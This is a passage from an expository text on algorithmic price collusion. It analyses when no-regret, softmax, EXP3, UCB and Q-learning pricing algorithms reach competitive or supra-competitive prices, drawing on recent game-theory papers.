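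Maiti and colleagues show that prices can stay high even if one of two firms has no swap regret. In their construction, firm 1 has no swap regret, while firm 2 has no external regret but does have swap regret. Firm 1 draws its price p from a distribution like the one above. Firm 2 then posts either one step above p or about half of p, with equal probability. Firm 1 wins half the time and earns p/2 on average. A slightly lower price would win no more often, and a price low enough to win every time would also earn at most p/2, so firm 1 cannot gain by changing its price. Firm 2 could earn much more by choosing a separate replacement for each price it posts, but external regret does not count those gains.

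The proof guarantees only tiny prices because its constants are crude. Without the grid, the same construction can be tuned by hand to work with B = e⁻³, or about 0.05. Customers then pay 0.15 on average, firm 1 earns 0.10 and firm 2 earns 0.05. That average price is far below 0.74, though other constructions may do better.

Maiti and colleagues prove that when there are three or more firms, two no-swap-regret learners are enough to hold every firm's profit to the same small amount, whatever kind of regret the others have. This is because whichever of the two posts the higher price can gain by lowering it.

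The results are similar when the firms have unequal costs. If both firms have no swap regret, the higher-cost firm earns no profit. If both have no external regret but may have swap regret, each can earn a fixed share of its monopoly profit under constant, linear, quadratic and exponential demand. Under constant demand, both can still do so for some costs when only one firm, whether the higher-cost or the lower-cost one, has no swap regret.

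### How much depends on demand?

No-regret learning can support high prices, but whether the no-regret guarantee determines the outcome depends on the game. In *No regret learning in oligopolies*, Nadav and Piliouras (2010) proved that under natural assumptions, no-regret play leads to the Nash outcome in Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities. In Bertrand competition, where firms choose prices, firms with no regret can sustain a wide range of positive profits.

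In Bertrand competition with identical goods, the shape of demand matters little. Maiti and colleagues prove that for any demand curve that does not rise with price, two firms with equal costs have a CCE in which each earns at least 1/(4e²), or 3.4%, of the monopoly profit. In their numerical results for four common demand curves, the best CCE gives each firm close to 1/e, or 37%, of the monopoly profit.

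The hand calculation explains that number. Suppose a single seller's profit s(p) rises smoothly from zero to its maximum, and let the common price exceed p with probability B/s(p) instead of B/p. A fixed price again earns B, and every later step is the same with profit in place of price. The proved constant is lower mainly because it must hold for coarse grids, where profit can double from one price to the next.

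They also prove an upper bound for many firms that holds for any such demand curve. With zero cost and constant demand, total profit is at most n·e^(1−n/2), plus a term that vanishes as the grid gets finer. This bound is looser than that of Feldman and colleagues and is uninformative below six firms, where it exceeds the monopoly profit. In their numerical results, profit is negligible beyond five firms.

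Logit demand is harder to analyse, but Nisan and Zerah construct a CCE for the case with no outside option, a cost of 0 and a price sensitivity of 1, where the Nash price is 2. Both firms charge a base price L with probability H/(L + H) and otherwise both charge a much higher price H, so the two prices contribute equally to average profit.

With L = 3 and H = 21, both firms charge 3 in seven rounds out of eight and 21 in the eighth. The average price is 5.25, and each firm serves half of the customers and earns 2.63 per round, compared with 1 at the Nash price. To exploit the expensive rounds, a firm would have to charge about 18 every round, which would earn almost nothing in the cheap rounds and 2.14 on average. A fixed price near 3 would do well in the cheap rounds but miss the high price in the expensive ones, earning about 1.7 on average. Nisan and Zerah prove that suitable values of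 H exist for every L above 2, so no-regret firms can sustain prices as high as they like.

But this construction needs customers who buy at any price. In the standard example, with the outside option, two firms gain much less from raising their prices together, since monopoly profit is only 51% above Nash profit. Compare what a firm earns when both firms charge the same price with what it would earn against that price by charging the Nash price of 1.473:

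| Common price | Profit from matching it | Profit from charging 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 0.2540 | 0.2548 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.310 |
| 1.80 | 0.327 | 0.340 |
| 1.925 | 0.3375 | 0.368 |

The Nash price of 1.473 earns more in every row, so each firm would have done better by always charging it, no matter how the firms mix these common prices. When the two prices differ, at least one firm would still gain by switching to 1.473, because the two firms' gains sum to a positive number. The only CCE in this example is therefore the Nash equilibrium, or prices close to it if the firms use a grid.

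With the parameters of Nisan and Zerah's simulation, the no-regret guarantee is therefore enough to explain, in the long run, why multiplicative weights reached the competitive price. Their theorem suggests that the guarantee could not explain this result, but the theorem applies to a different market. The guarantee works slowly because the gains in the table are small. After 10,000 rounds, the regret bound for a well-tuned softmax seller is still 0.010 per round, and comparing the bound with those gains is not enough on its own to rule out an average common price of 1.75.

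### One firm learns and the other optimises

A CCE describes a market in which every firm has low regret. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which only one firm does. That firm, the learner, commits to a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimiser, knows this and chooses the pricing policy that earns it the most.

Suppose first that the optimiser ignores the learner's prices and draws a new price uniformly between 0 and 1 in every round. The learner then faces the same distribution each time, so it can have low regret only by charging the best fixed price against that distribution in almost every round. In the game with identical goods, a price of p wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p), so the learner settles near 1/2 and earns 1/4. The optimiser wins whenever its own draw is below 1/2, and it earns 1/8.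 The average price is 0.375.

The optimiser can do better with the distribution from the worked example, Pr[x ≥ p] = B/p. Every fixed price between B and 1 then earns the learner about B. A slight tilt of the distribution makes a price just below 1 the best of them, and the learner settles there. The learner sells only in the rounds when the optimiser posts 1. In all other rounds the optimiser wins, and its average profit is

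B ln(1/B)

Profit is highest at B = 1/e, where each firm earns 0.368 and customers pay 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same values numerically for grids of up to 200 prices.

The optimiser does not need to find the best policy for prices to be high. If it earns c per round by any method, it must have charged at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have earned at least c²/8 by charging c/2 throughout, so low regret guarantees it about that much. Any optimiser that does at least as well as uniform random pricing therefore pushes prices up, and the learner shares in the profit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a similar result for logit demand when consumers are sufficiently sensitive to price. Their version has no outside option, so total demand is fixed, as it is in Nisan and Zerah's theorem.

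Undercutting would not benefit the optimiser for long. When the learner's price is just below 1, the optimiser could post a slightly lower price and earn nearly 1 per round instead of 0.37, but the learner would gradually find that high prices no longer sell and lower its own. The optimiser therefore has external regret of about 0.6 per round but no policy regret. Because of the external regret, the two firms are not in a CCE. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if the learner has no swap regret, neither firm could gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other algorithm, so the two algorithms form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

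They conclude that economists may have to widen the definition of collusion, because neither algorithm contains a threat and both firms optimise. Whether the case counts as tacit collusion under the usual definition is debatable. The optimiser's prices do not react to anything, and the learner reacts only by looking for its own best price. A forced-deviation test would probably find nothing, because the undercut lasts only one round. Yet the learner's response would make a lasting price cut unprofitable, as punishment does in the textbook account.

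The result means that a firm using a softmax rule over accumulated payoffs may end up at a competitive price against one rival and near the monopoly price against another, because its no-regret guarantee alone does not determine the price. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive when both firms use such rules and sell identical goods.

### Markets with both humans and AI agents

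*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies the reverse situation, in which most sellers are sophisticated and a few are simple learners. The AI agents play an equilibrium of the repeated game, possibly at the monopoly price of 1. One seller then stops using its agent and sets prices by hand, which the paper models as switching to a no-regret strategy. The other agents keep their strategies.

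If the agents threaten to charge zero forever after any price cut, the human soon undercuts and the market price collapses. Milder threats can also sustain the original equilibrium. When N firms share the market at a price of 1, each earns 1/N, so a threat to charge 1/N after any price cut is enough to deter a firm that looks ahead. When a human triggers this threat, the price falls only to about 1/N.

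A random threat keeps prices higher. Suppose that only one designated agent responds to the human, by drawing prices from the distribution in the worked example with B = 1/N, while all the others stay at 1. The human can earn no more than about 1/N, so the threat still deters firms that look ahead. But the human's best reply is now a price just below 1, and customers pay

(1 + ln N)/N

on average. Collina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium does better than this by more than a constant factor, as long as the human replaces a seller whose profit was at most the median. Such a seller earned at most about 2/N before. In equilibrium it could not have expected to gain by switching, so it earns no more than that afterwards. A no-regret seller with such a low profit can exist only in a market where the other firms' prices are usually low.

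With several humans, the bound does not depend on what the agents do. If M sellers have no regret, the average price is at most M/eᴹ⁻¹, the same formula as in a market with only those M sellers.

| Number of firms | Highest average price if all have no regret | Average price with one human and equilibrium agents, from the construction above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
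| 10 | 0.001 | 0.33 |

So a single human lowers the price considerably in a large market but still leaves it well above cost. However, the price can stay near 1 in two cases. The first is when the human replaces the most profitable seller. In that equilibrium, the agents use threats to keep one another's prices at 1 but let one favoured firm charge a step less and take the whole market. A human in the favoured position would learn to charge that lower price too. The second is when the agents notice that a human has taken over and settle on a new equilibrium among themselves.

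The second exception weakens the paper's message that collusion is fragile, since a capable agent could well notice that a competitor has changed its behaviour. The model also assumes that goods are identical and that people who set prices by hand have no regret. Collina and colleagues do cite laboratory experiments in which prices rose as more sellers adopted algorithms, which fits the theory.

### What a guarantee permits and what an algorithm produces

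Some no-regret learners can reach the CCE in this section. Monnot and Piliouras show in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* that no-regret play leads to CCE and that suitably designed no-regret learners can reach any CCE. Maiti and colleagues give an explicit design for two firms. Both learners store the same list of price pairs, about √T rounds long, in which each pair appears in proportion to its probability in the chosen equilibrium. Each learner repeatedly plays its own prices from the list until its rival departs from the list, then switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm.

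These learners satisfy the no-regret guarantee against any opponent. While both follow the list, the equilibrium ensures that no fixed price would have done noticeably better, and after a mismatch the standard algorithm keeps regret low. But two firms could hardly install matching lists without arranging it beforehand, which a competition authority would probably regard as an agreement. The design proves that high prices are compatible with no regret, but it does not make them likely among firms that choose their software independently. Maiti and colleagues warn that their theorem does not describe what an arbitrary no-regret learner will do.

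Softmax sellers have no shared list. In each round they draw their prices independently, from probabilities that depend on past payoffs. If those probabilities converge, the two firms' prices become statistically independent, and an independent CCE is a Nash equilibrium, possibly one in which firms randomise. To stay at any other CCE, the sellers' probabilities would have to keep changing, with both firms shifting together towards high prices and back towards low ones. Their common history could in principle produce such a cycle.

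Ordinary learning rules produce cycles of this kind in some games. In *Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, Ligett and Piliouras describe a game for three players arranged in a ring, each of whom wants to differ from the player before. A player earns 1 for picking heads when the previous player picks tails, and M for picking tails when the previous player picks heads. In the only Nash equilibrium, the three together earn 3M/(M + 1), which is always less than 3. When they follow the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, which is the softmax rule, they approach, without any arrangement, a cycle in which they earn M + 1 in total. If M = 9, they earn 10 in the cycle and 2.7 in the equilibrium. Whether pricing games have such cycles has to be checked for each rule and each game.

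Even the stronger guarantee may not determine the price. Maiti and colleagues ran two no-swap-regret learners, each built from many copies of a softmax rule, for ten million rounds in a market where customers buy at any price up to 1. One firm had a cost of 0, and the other had a cost of 1 and so could never make a profit. The most common market price was about 0.8, although the low-cost firm might be expected to charge close to 1. The price fell to about 0.7 when the low-cost firm learned faster and undercut sooner, and rose to about 0.9 when the high-cost firm learned faster and retreated to high prices sooner.

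## Which prices do softmax rules reach when they play each other?

In the logit market without an outside option, two no-regret sellers can keep switching together between prices of 3 and 21, but not if both use multiplicative weights, the softmax rule over accumulated profits. Against a rival that follows this pattern, a fixed price of about 18 would have earned more in total than either 3 or 21. Multiplicative weights ranks prices by these totals, so it soon charges about 18 nearly every time and abandons both 3 and 21. The rule is much more predictable than the no-regret guarantee alone would suggest, because the guarantee limits only how much a seller loses overall, while the softmax formula also determines which prices the seller charges.

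### Two classes of learners

A mean-based learner almost never charges a price whose average past payoff is clearly below another's. Formally, for some sequence of thresholds γₜ that shrinks to zero, the learner charges price a in round t with probability at most γₜ whenever a's average past payoff is more than γₜ below that of some other price.

The softmax formula has this property if its temperature grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose that price a has earned γ less per round than price a′ over t rounds. Its total is then γt lower, and the formula makes it less likely than a′ by a factor of

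exp(−γt/τ)

which goes to zero as long as t/τ keeps growing.

Nisan and Zerah define a broader class, domination-avoiding learners. A price is δ-dominated if some other price would have earned strictly more in at least a share 1 − δ of the rounds so far. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that it plays δ-dominated prices in at most a share ε of rounds in the long run, whatever its rivals do. Every mean-based learner is domination-avoiding, because on a finite price grid the profit gap between two prices has a smallest nonzero size, so a price that earns less in nearly every round also falls clearly behind on average. No-swap-regret learners are also domination-avoiding, although none of them is mean-based.

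Whether a softmax rule with a changing temperature is mean-based depends on how the temperature is applied. One method divides the whole running total of profits by a temperature that rises like √t. This method keeps the no-regret guarantee and is mean-based by the calculation above. Nisan and Zerah analyse a version that multiplies each price's weight by exp(ηₜuₜ) in round t, where uₜ is the price's profit in that round. The learning rate ηₜ falls like 1/√t, so early profits permanently count more than later ones.

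Suppose that price A earns 0.1 more than price B in each of the first 5,000 rounds, and B earns 0.2 more than A in each of the next 5,000. B is then ahead by 0.05 per round on average, but with ηₜ = 1/√t, A's weight is still about ten times B's, so this version is not mean-based. The seller charges A nearly throughout and loses almost 0.05 per round compared with always charging B. The loss does not shrink if both periods are longer, so this version also lacks the no-regret guarantee, although Nisan and Zerah present the falling rate as a way to secure it. The rule is still domination-avoiding. Nisan and Zerah prove that a bad price's later losses outweigh its few successes even in the worst case, where those successes all come at the very start, when the learning rate is highest.

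The analysis also covers sellers that run a separate copy of a learner for each context, such as each pair of prices in the previous round. If a price has lost to another in nearly every round overall, it has also lost in nearly every round of any context that comes up often. A seller that runs a domination-avoiding learner in each of finitely many contexts is therefore domination-avoiding itself, even if it remembers the last round's prices. Q-learning is not domination-avoiding because its scores include future profits.

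| Softmax rule | No-regret | Mean-based | Domination-avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature tuned to a known number of rounds | Yes | Yes | Yes, if restarted for ever longer runs |
| Totals divided by a temperature that rises like √t | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate copy of the previous rule for each context | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Each round's profit weighted by a falling learning rate | No | No | Yes |
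| Fixed temperature on totals, endless play | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed temperature on average profits | No | No | No |

A learner can thus be domination-avoiding without being no-regret. Even fictitious play, which adds no randomness at all, belongs to the class.

### Eliminating prices step by step

Nisan and Zerah's main theorem holds for any finite game with any number of players. One action strictly dominates another if it earns more against every combination of the other players' actions. Iterated elimination removes all dominated actions, then any that become dominated in the smaller game, and so on until no dominated actions remain. If every player is domination-avoiding, the share of rounds in which anyone plays a removed action goes to zero.

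The proof follows the same steps. Suppose price a earns less than a′ against every price that the rival still charges with some lasting frequency. Then a can match or beat a′ only against prices the rival has almost stopped charging, so a earns less in nearly every round and becomes δ-dominated. The seller then drops a, which may leave one of the rival's prices dominated in turn, and the process repeats.

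In the benchmark logit market, a firm's profit rises with its own price up to a single peak and then falls, and the peak moves to a higher price when the rival charges more. If the rival never charges more than 2.0, the firm's best reply is at most 1.687, the best reply to 2.0 from the first-order condition. A price of 1.687 therefore earns more than any higher price in every round, so the higher prices are eliminated. Once neither firm charges more than 1.687, the same argument eliminates every price above the best reply to 1.687. It also eliminates low prices, starting from the cost of 1.

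| Step | Lowest price left | Highest price left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 1.319 | 1.687 |
| 2 | 1.412 | 1.566 |
| 3 | 1.448 | 1.513 |
| 4 | 1.462 | 1.490 |
| 5 | 1.469 | 1.480 |

Each step removes more than half of the remaining distance to the Nash price of 1.473. In this market, the Nash equilibrium is also the only CCE, so the no-regret guarantee leads to the same long-run price. Without an outside option, elimination and the no-regret guarantee give different results. In the example with prices of 3 and 21, the best reply to 21 is about 18.2, the best reply to that is 15.5, then 13.0, and the tenth is below 3. Elimination ends at the Nash price of 2, far below other prices consistent with the no-regret guarantee.

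On a grid of prices, elimination stops slightly short of the Nash price. Nisan and Zerah prove that if neighbouring prices are at most ε apart and the grid's range includes the Nash price, only prices within 2ε of it survive. They conclude that two domination-avoiding sellers charge such prices in almost all rounds in the long run. For very fine grids, the distance shrinks to about one grid step.

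The standard grid of fifteen prices has steps of 0.039, so the corollary allows prices from about 1.40 to 1.55. Elimination on the grid itself narrows this range. The first step leaves six prices between 1.47 and 1.66, the second leaves three between 1.47 and 1.54, and the third leaves only 1.47 and 1.51. Elimination stops there because the grid has two Nash equilibria, one with both firms at 1.47 and one with both at 1.51. The higher one is very weak, since a firm that undercuts from 1.51 to 1.47 loses only 0.00007 per round. If the rival uses only these two prices, 1.51 is the better choice only when the rival charges it in more than 94% of rounds.

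### How fast the softmax weights follow

Nisan and Zerah simulated two sellers on a grid of fifteen prices in the benchmark market for one million rounds. In one experiment both sellers used multiplicative weights, and in another both used Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to accumulated profits. The learning rate was 0.005, which corresponds to a temperature of 200 on accumulated profits. Prices converged to the competitive equilibrium in both experiments.

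The theorem does not say how long this takes, but the softmax formula does. Whatever the rival charges, a price of 1.97 earns at least 0.083 less per round than 1.66. If profits enter the formula unscaled, the odds between the two prices change by a factor of at least exp(0.083/200) each round, and after 10,000 rounds 1.97 is more than 60 times less likely than 1.66. The later steps are slower because the differences in profit are smaller:

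| Comparison | Rival's highest price | Smallest gap in profit per round | Rounds for odds of 60 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 against 1.66 | 1.97 | 0.083 | 10,000 |
| 1.66 against 1.54 | 1.66 | 0.011 | 73,000 |
| 1.54 against 1.51 | 1.54 | 0.0016 | 515,000 |

The times assume that the rival always charges the price that makes the gap smallest, so each step could be faster. They also leave out any lead that the higher price may have built up in earlier rounds, and such a lead would slow the process. A million rounds is long enough for most of the elimination, but not excessively long.

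Separate copies for each context would learn much more slowly. There are 225 possible pairs of prices in the previous round, and if play were spread evenly over them, each copy would play only about 4,400 of the million rounds, too few to complete even the first step.

### Mean-based sellers in other markets

Nisan and Zerah extended earlier work on mean-based learners. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) had proved in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* that mean-based learners in any finite game eventually play only the actions that survive a stronger kind of elimination, which also removes any action dominated by a random mixture of other actions. Their theorem allows random noise in profits and sellers that enter the market at different times.

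The stronger elimination is necessary when goods are identical. If the rival charges 0.50, a firm sells nothing at either 0.90 or 0.89, so neither price strictly dominates the other, and Nisan and Zerah's procedure removes almost nothing. But a mean-based seller compares what each price earns on average. If 0.90 is the highest price either firm still charges, then 0.89 or the lowest price, 0.01, earns more on average, for the same reason that correlated equilibrium rules out high prices. The seller therefore gives up 0.90, then 0.89, and so on down to the lowest price above cost.

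This can take a long time because, with prices in cents and customers who buy at any price up to 1, the better alternative may earn only 0.0025 more per round than 0.90. The argument also assumes that learners respond to average payoffs, which a learner that is domination-avoiding but not mean-based need not do. When goods are identical, neither theorem covers multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls each round.

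With linear demand, at most two neighbouring grid prices remain. Bichler and colleagues checked logit demand only numerically, and Nisan and Zerah later proved the result for two identical firms.

### Which algorithms priced competitively?

Bichler and colleagues also tested several algorithms that receive only the profit from the price they charged. Exp3 adapts multiplicative weights to this setting by applying the softmax to estimates of the profits from all prices, including those it did not charge. The ε-greedy rule usually charges the price with the best average profit so far and otherwise picks a price at random. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for the profit of each price, draws a value from each, and charges the price with the highest draw. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to the average profit of prices it has tried less often and charges the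 price with the highest total.

They ran every pairing of these four in five duopolies, with 21 prices, 250,000 rounds and ten runs each. The Nash and monopoly prices were 0.05 and 0.48 with identical goods, 0.40 and 0.80 with linear demand, and 1.50 and 1.90 with logit demand. The other two markets also used linear and logit demand, but with unequal firms.

Prices ended close to the Nash level in nearly all pairings, but UCB playing against itself led to high prices under all three kinds of demand. Prices were slightly high when UCB played ε-greedy, and clearly high when it played an older variant of UCB. The high prices moved erratically within runs and varied widely between runs, so they did not reflect a stable agreement.

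UCB is deterministic except when breaking ties, so it is not a softmax rule, and it can have large regret when its rivals adapt. The exception therefore does not contradict either theorem. The exception probably arises because two similar sellers try the same prices at the same time and make correlated errors.

The competitive results for Exp3 are more relevant here, but they do not test the theorem directly because the version in the duopoly experiments explores at a fixed rate and is not mean-based. Bichler and colleagues avoided the mean-based version because its exploration declines too slowly to be practical, but they did run it in the linear market, along with multiplicative weights with feedback on the profits of all prices. Both reached prices close to the Nash level, multiplicative weights within a few rounds and Exp3 after many more.

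Adding sellers lowered prices in the UCB markets. The abstract of the published version of *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* states that supra-competitive pricing "vanishes as the number of competing sellers increases", but the appendix reports prices above the Nash level in markets of up to ten UCB sellers. In ten-seller markets where some sellers used UCB and others used Exp3, prices were high only if most sellers used UCB.

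Two further experiments show how a softmax seller can charge high prices for a long time without colluding. In the first, one seller was alone in the logit market for 50,000 rounds before a second entered. Both Exp3 and Thompson sampling started lowering prices immediately, but neither had come all the way down to the competitive price after 250,000 rounds. Bichler and colleagues note that the first seller's probability of charging a low price can become so small that a computer treats it as zero.

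A seller that applies the softmax to accumulated profits has the same difficulty even if it sees the profit of every price. When it is alone in the market, 1.80 earns 0.112 more per round than 1.50, a lead of about 5,600 over 50,000 rounds. After a rival enters and charges 1.50, the first seller earns 0.066 less per round at 1.80 than at 1.50. The accumulated profit for 1.50 therefore takes another 84,000 rounds to overtake that for 1.80, although the seller would move to prices in between sooner. Until then, its old profits keep its price high, which an observer could easily mistake for restraint.

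The second experiment used a demand model of the American breakfast cereal market, with 24 products and five firms. Each product had its own learner, and learners for the same firm shared its profit. With Exp3, prices rose steeply at first and then declined, much more slowly in one of the two markets than in the other. With Thompson sampling, about half of the runs in one market still had high prices after 500,000 rounds. Bichler and colleagues suspect slow convergence is the cause. Competitive prices in a small duopoly are therefore weak evidence of what the same algorithms would do in a complicated market over a realistic period.

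### Softmax at a fixed temperature

A softmax over average profits with a fixed temperature behaves differently from all the other rules in the table of variants, because it never stops charging inferior prices. If two such sellers' averages settle down, each seller's probabilities x must satisfy

xᵢ = exp(πᵢ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(πⱼ(x)/τ)

where πᵢ(x) is the expected profit from price i when the rival draws its price from x. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. Each seller responds to the other's actual behaviour, but with errors, and costly errors are less common than cheap ones. As the temperature falls to zero the errors disappear, and the outcome approaches a Nash equilibrium.

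Solving the condition numerically for the benchmark market and the standard grid gives approximately these values:

| Temperature | Average price | Profit index | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.51 | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.42 | 0.025 |
| Very high (uniform choice) | 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.034 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the sellers obtain about two fifths of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, although neither seller's strategy depends on what the other did in the last round. This happens for two reasons. A seller's errors raise its average price, and its rival's best reply is to charge more too. Also, only two of the fifteen prices on the grid are below the Nash price, so most errors are upward.

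The grid accounts for most of the effect at low temperatures. If it extended down to cost with the same spacing, the average price at a temperature of 0.01 would be about 1.49 instead of 1.51. The remaining excess over 1.473 arises because pricing too high reduces profit less than pricing too low by the same amount.

Lowering the temperature over time would bring these prices down, but two sellers who colluded by threatening punishment would have no reason to stop when their choices became less noisy.

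### Where the predictions stop

Nisan and Zerah prove their pricing corollary only for two identical firms, but the result probably holds more generally. Bichler and colleagues cite Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who showed that with logit demand and continuous prices, repeated elimination leads to a unique Nash equilibrium. The two facts behind the elimination in the benchmark market also don't depend on the firms having equal costs.

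Time is a more serious restriction because both theorems are about the long run. Bichler and colleagues mention a report that the price of the average product on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that pace, the 10,000 rounds for the first step of elimination would take ten weeks, and the million rounds of Nisan and Zerah's simulation would take 19 years. Costs and demand would change many times over such a period. A faster learning rate would shorten this period but weaken the no-regret guarantee.

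The theorems also require every seller to belong to the right class. If a softmax seller faces an optimiser that draws its prices from a well-chosen distribution, none of the optimiser's prices are eliminated, and both sellers can end up with high prices.

Finally, both theorems restrict behaviour only when elimination removes at least one action. In the three-player ring game of the previous section, no action dominates another, so the theorems allow any behaviour, including the profitable cycle that multiplicative weights approaches in continuous time.

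## What if a firm sees only the profit from the price it charged?

The competitive results for multiplicative weights assume that after each round a seller learns what it would have earned at every price. A shop that charged 1.66 sees only its profit at 1.66. To calculate its profit at 1.54, it would need its rival's price and the demand curve, and many sellers have neither. A softmax rule can keep its no-regret guarantee under this bandit feedback, but only if it corrects for the seller having tried some prices much more often than others.

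### Dividing by the probability

EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", is a softmax rule with one change. Suppose that the seller charges price i with probability xᵢ and earns uᵢ. It then credits that price with

ûᵢ = uᵢ/xᵢ

and credits every other price with 0. The credit for a single round is nearly always wrong. But price i receives it only with probability xᵢ, so its average credit is xᵢ · uᵢ/xᵢ = uᵢ, which is what the price would have earned. The accumulated credits are therefore equal, on average, to the totals that a seller with full feedback would use.

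In the version that is simplest to analyse, the seller records shortfalls, meaning the highest possible profit minus the profit earned. It divides each shortfall by the probability of choosing the price it charged, then subtracts the result from that price's total. The totals for the prices it uses keep falling while the total for a neglected price doesn't change, so the neglected price catches up until the seller tries it again. An ordinary average of past profits has no such effect, because an untried price's average doesn't change and the other averages need not keep falling.

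The regret proof changes in one place. With full feedback, the error term was at most uₘₐₓ²/(2τ) per round. It depends on the squares of the scores added in that round, and dividing by a small probability makes some of them very large. If uᵢ now stands for the shortfall, the average of Σ xᵢûᵢ² over the seller's own draw is Σ uᵢ², which is at most N uₘₐₓ² for N prices. Hence

Total regret ≤ τ log N + T N uₘₐₓ²/(2τ)

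and at the best temperature this is uₘₐₓ √(2TN log N), or √N times the bound with full feedback.

With 15 prices and 10,000 rounds on the standard grid of the logit market, the regret bound rises from 0.010 to 0.039 per round when a firm sees only the profit from the price it charged. This is still below the regret of 0.074 per round for a firm that always charges the monopoly price against a rival doing the same. The firm needs 150,000 rounds to bring the bound back to 0.010. The bound is on expected regret, and individual runs vary a lot because the credits are rare and large. Some variants of EXP3 add a little uniform exploration to limit this variation.

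### One example, two updates

Take the logit market, but let each seller choose only between the monopoly price of 1.925 and the Nash price of 1.473. A seller's profit is then:

| Own price | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 0.3375 | 0.118 |
| 1.473 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The low price earns a seller more whatever the rival does, but both sellers earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one.

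Now suppose that both sellers charge 1.925 with probability 0.9 in each of the first 50 rounds and with probability 0.1 in each of the next 50. They draw their prices independently. On average, one seller's records look like this:

| | Price 1.925 | Price 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per use, first 50 rounds | 0.316 | 0.353 |
| Profit per use, last 50 rounds | 0.140 | 0.237 |
| Times used, first and last 50 rounds | 45 and 5 | 5 and 45 |
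| Running average | 0.298 | 0.249 |
| Accumulated EXP3 credit | 22.8 | 29.5 |
| Total from always charging this price | 22.8 | 29.5 |

The running average ranks the high price above the low one, although the low price would have earned more in both halves. The seller mostly charged 1.925 when its rival did too, and mostly charged 1.473 when its rival's price was also low, so the averages compare rounds with a high-priced rival to rounds with a low-priced one. EXP3 corrects for this by dividing each profit by the probability of charging the price that earned it. Its credit for the high price is 45 × 0.316/0.9 from the first half plus 5 × 0.140/0.1 from the second, so the five observations from the second half count as fifty.

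At a temperature of 0.05, a softmax over the two averages would charge the high price 73% of the time in the next round. EXP3, with the temperature taken from its bound for 100 rounds, would charge the low price 82% of the time if its credits were at their expected values. A longer record of the same kind would not help the seller using averages, because the averages would stay the same. A softmax over running averages therefore has no general no-regret guarantee under bandit feedback, whatever its temperature schedule.

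### How estimates become coupled

In this example, the two sellers' probabilities moved together by assumption. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza explain how independent learners can produce this pattern themselves, through a mechanism they call spontaneous coupling.

Their main example is another prisoner's dilemma. Two players each have two dollars, which they can keep or invest in a shared pot. The pot grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is split equally. If both invest, each ends up with 2g, and if both keep their money, each has 2. If only one invests, she ends up with g and the other has 2 + g. Each player does better by keeping her money, whatever the other does.

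The players use Q-learning without any memory of earlier moves, so they cannot learn to retaliate. They are ε-greedy, meaning they pick a random action with probability ε. A player updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. With ε = 0.1, the players learned to keep their money when g was low. When g was high, they mostly invested it, but kept it for short periods.

While both players are investing, they estimate that investing earns about 2g. When they occasionally try keeping, they earn even more, so the estimate for keeping gradually rises until it exceeds the estimate for investing. One player switches to keeping, and the other soon follows. Keeping now earns only 2, and its estimate drops fast because both players choose it in nearly every round. The estimate for investing hardly changes. With ε = 0.1, a player takes its less favoured action in 5% of rounds, so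 it revises that estimate one-nineteenth as often as the other. The estimate for investing therefore still reflects the rounds in which both players invested, and both go back to investing.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling cannot last if exploration is at least

ε(g) = 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For g = 1.2 this is 18% of rounds, but for g = 1.8 it is 67%, far more than most firms would tolerate. Below the threshold, the initial estimates determine whether the players end up keeping their money or investing at least half of the time. The proof uses a continuous-time approximation and assumes that both players start with the same estimates. That assumption is restrictive, although the authors report that the system tends towards a similar outcome without it.

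Coupling also disappears if the learner revises all its estimates at the same speed, and such learners end up playing only undominated actions. Full feedback makes the speeds equal. Dividing each update by the probability of choosing that action does so on average, since an action taken one time in twenty then gets an update twenty times as large. This probably helps explain why Bichler and colleagues found near-competitive prices with Exp3 in small markets. A softmax over ordinary averages still revises its estimates at uneven speeds, which makes coupling possible, though its choices change more gradually than those of an ε-greedy learner when two estimates are close.

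### Correlated experiments

Sellers can also make mistakes because they run the same experiments at the same time. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai studied this in a 2021 article, *Algorithmic collusion*. Each of two firms faced the demand curve 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r, where p is its own price and r its rival's. Each used the UCB rule to choose among 91 prices for two million rounds and ignored the other firm. Prices ended close to the Nash price of 0.40 when random noise in profits was large, and close to the monopoly price of 0.80 when it was small.

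A short calculation explains both results. Suppose that whenever a firm's price is one cent higher than usual, its rival's price is ρ cents higher on average. The firm then sees its sales fall at the rate 0.9 − 0.6ρ instead of 0.9, so customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. If both firms choose the best price for the demand they think they face, they settle at

p = 0.48/(1.2 − 0.6ρ)

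This gives a price of 0.40 if the firms' prices are unrelated, 0.53 if ρ is one half, and the monopoly price of 0.80 if they move in step.

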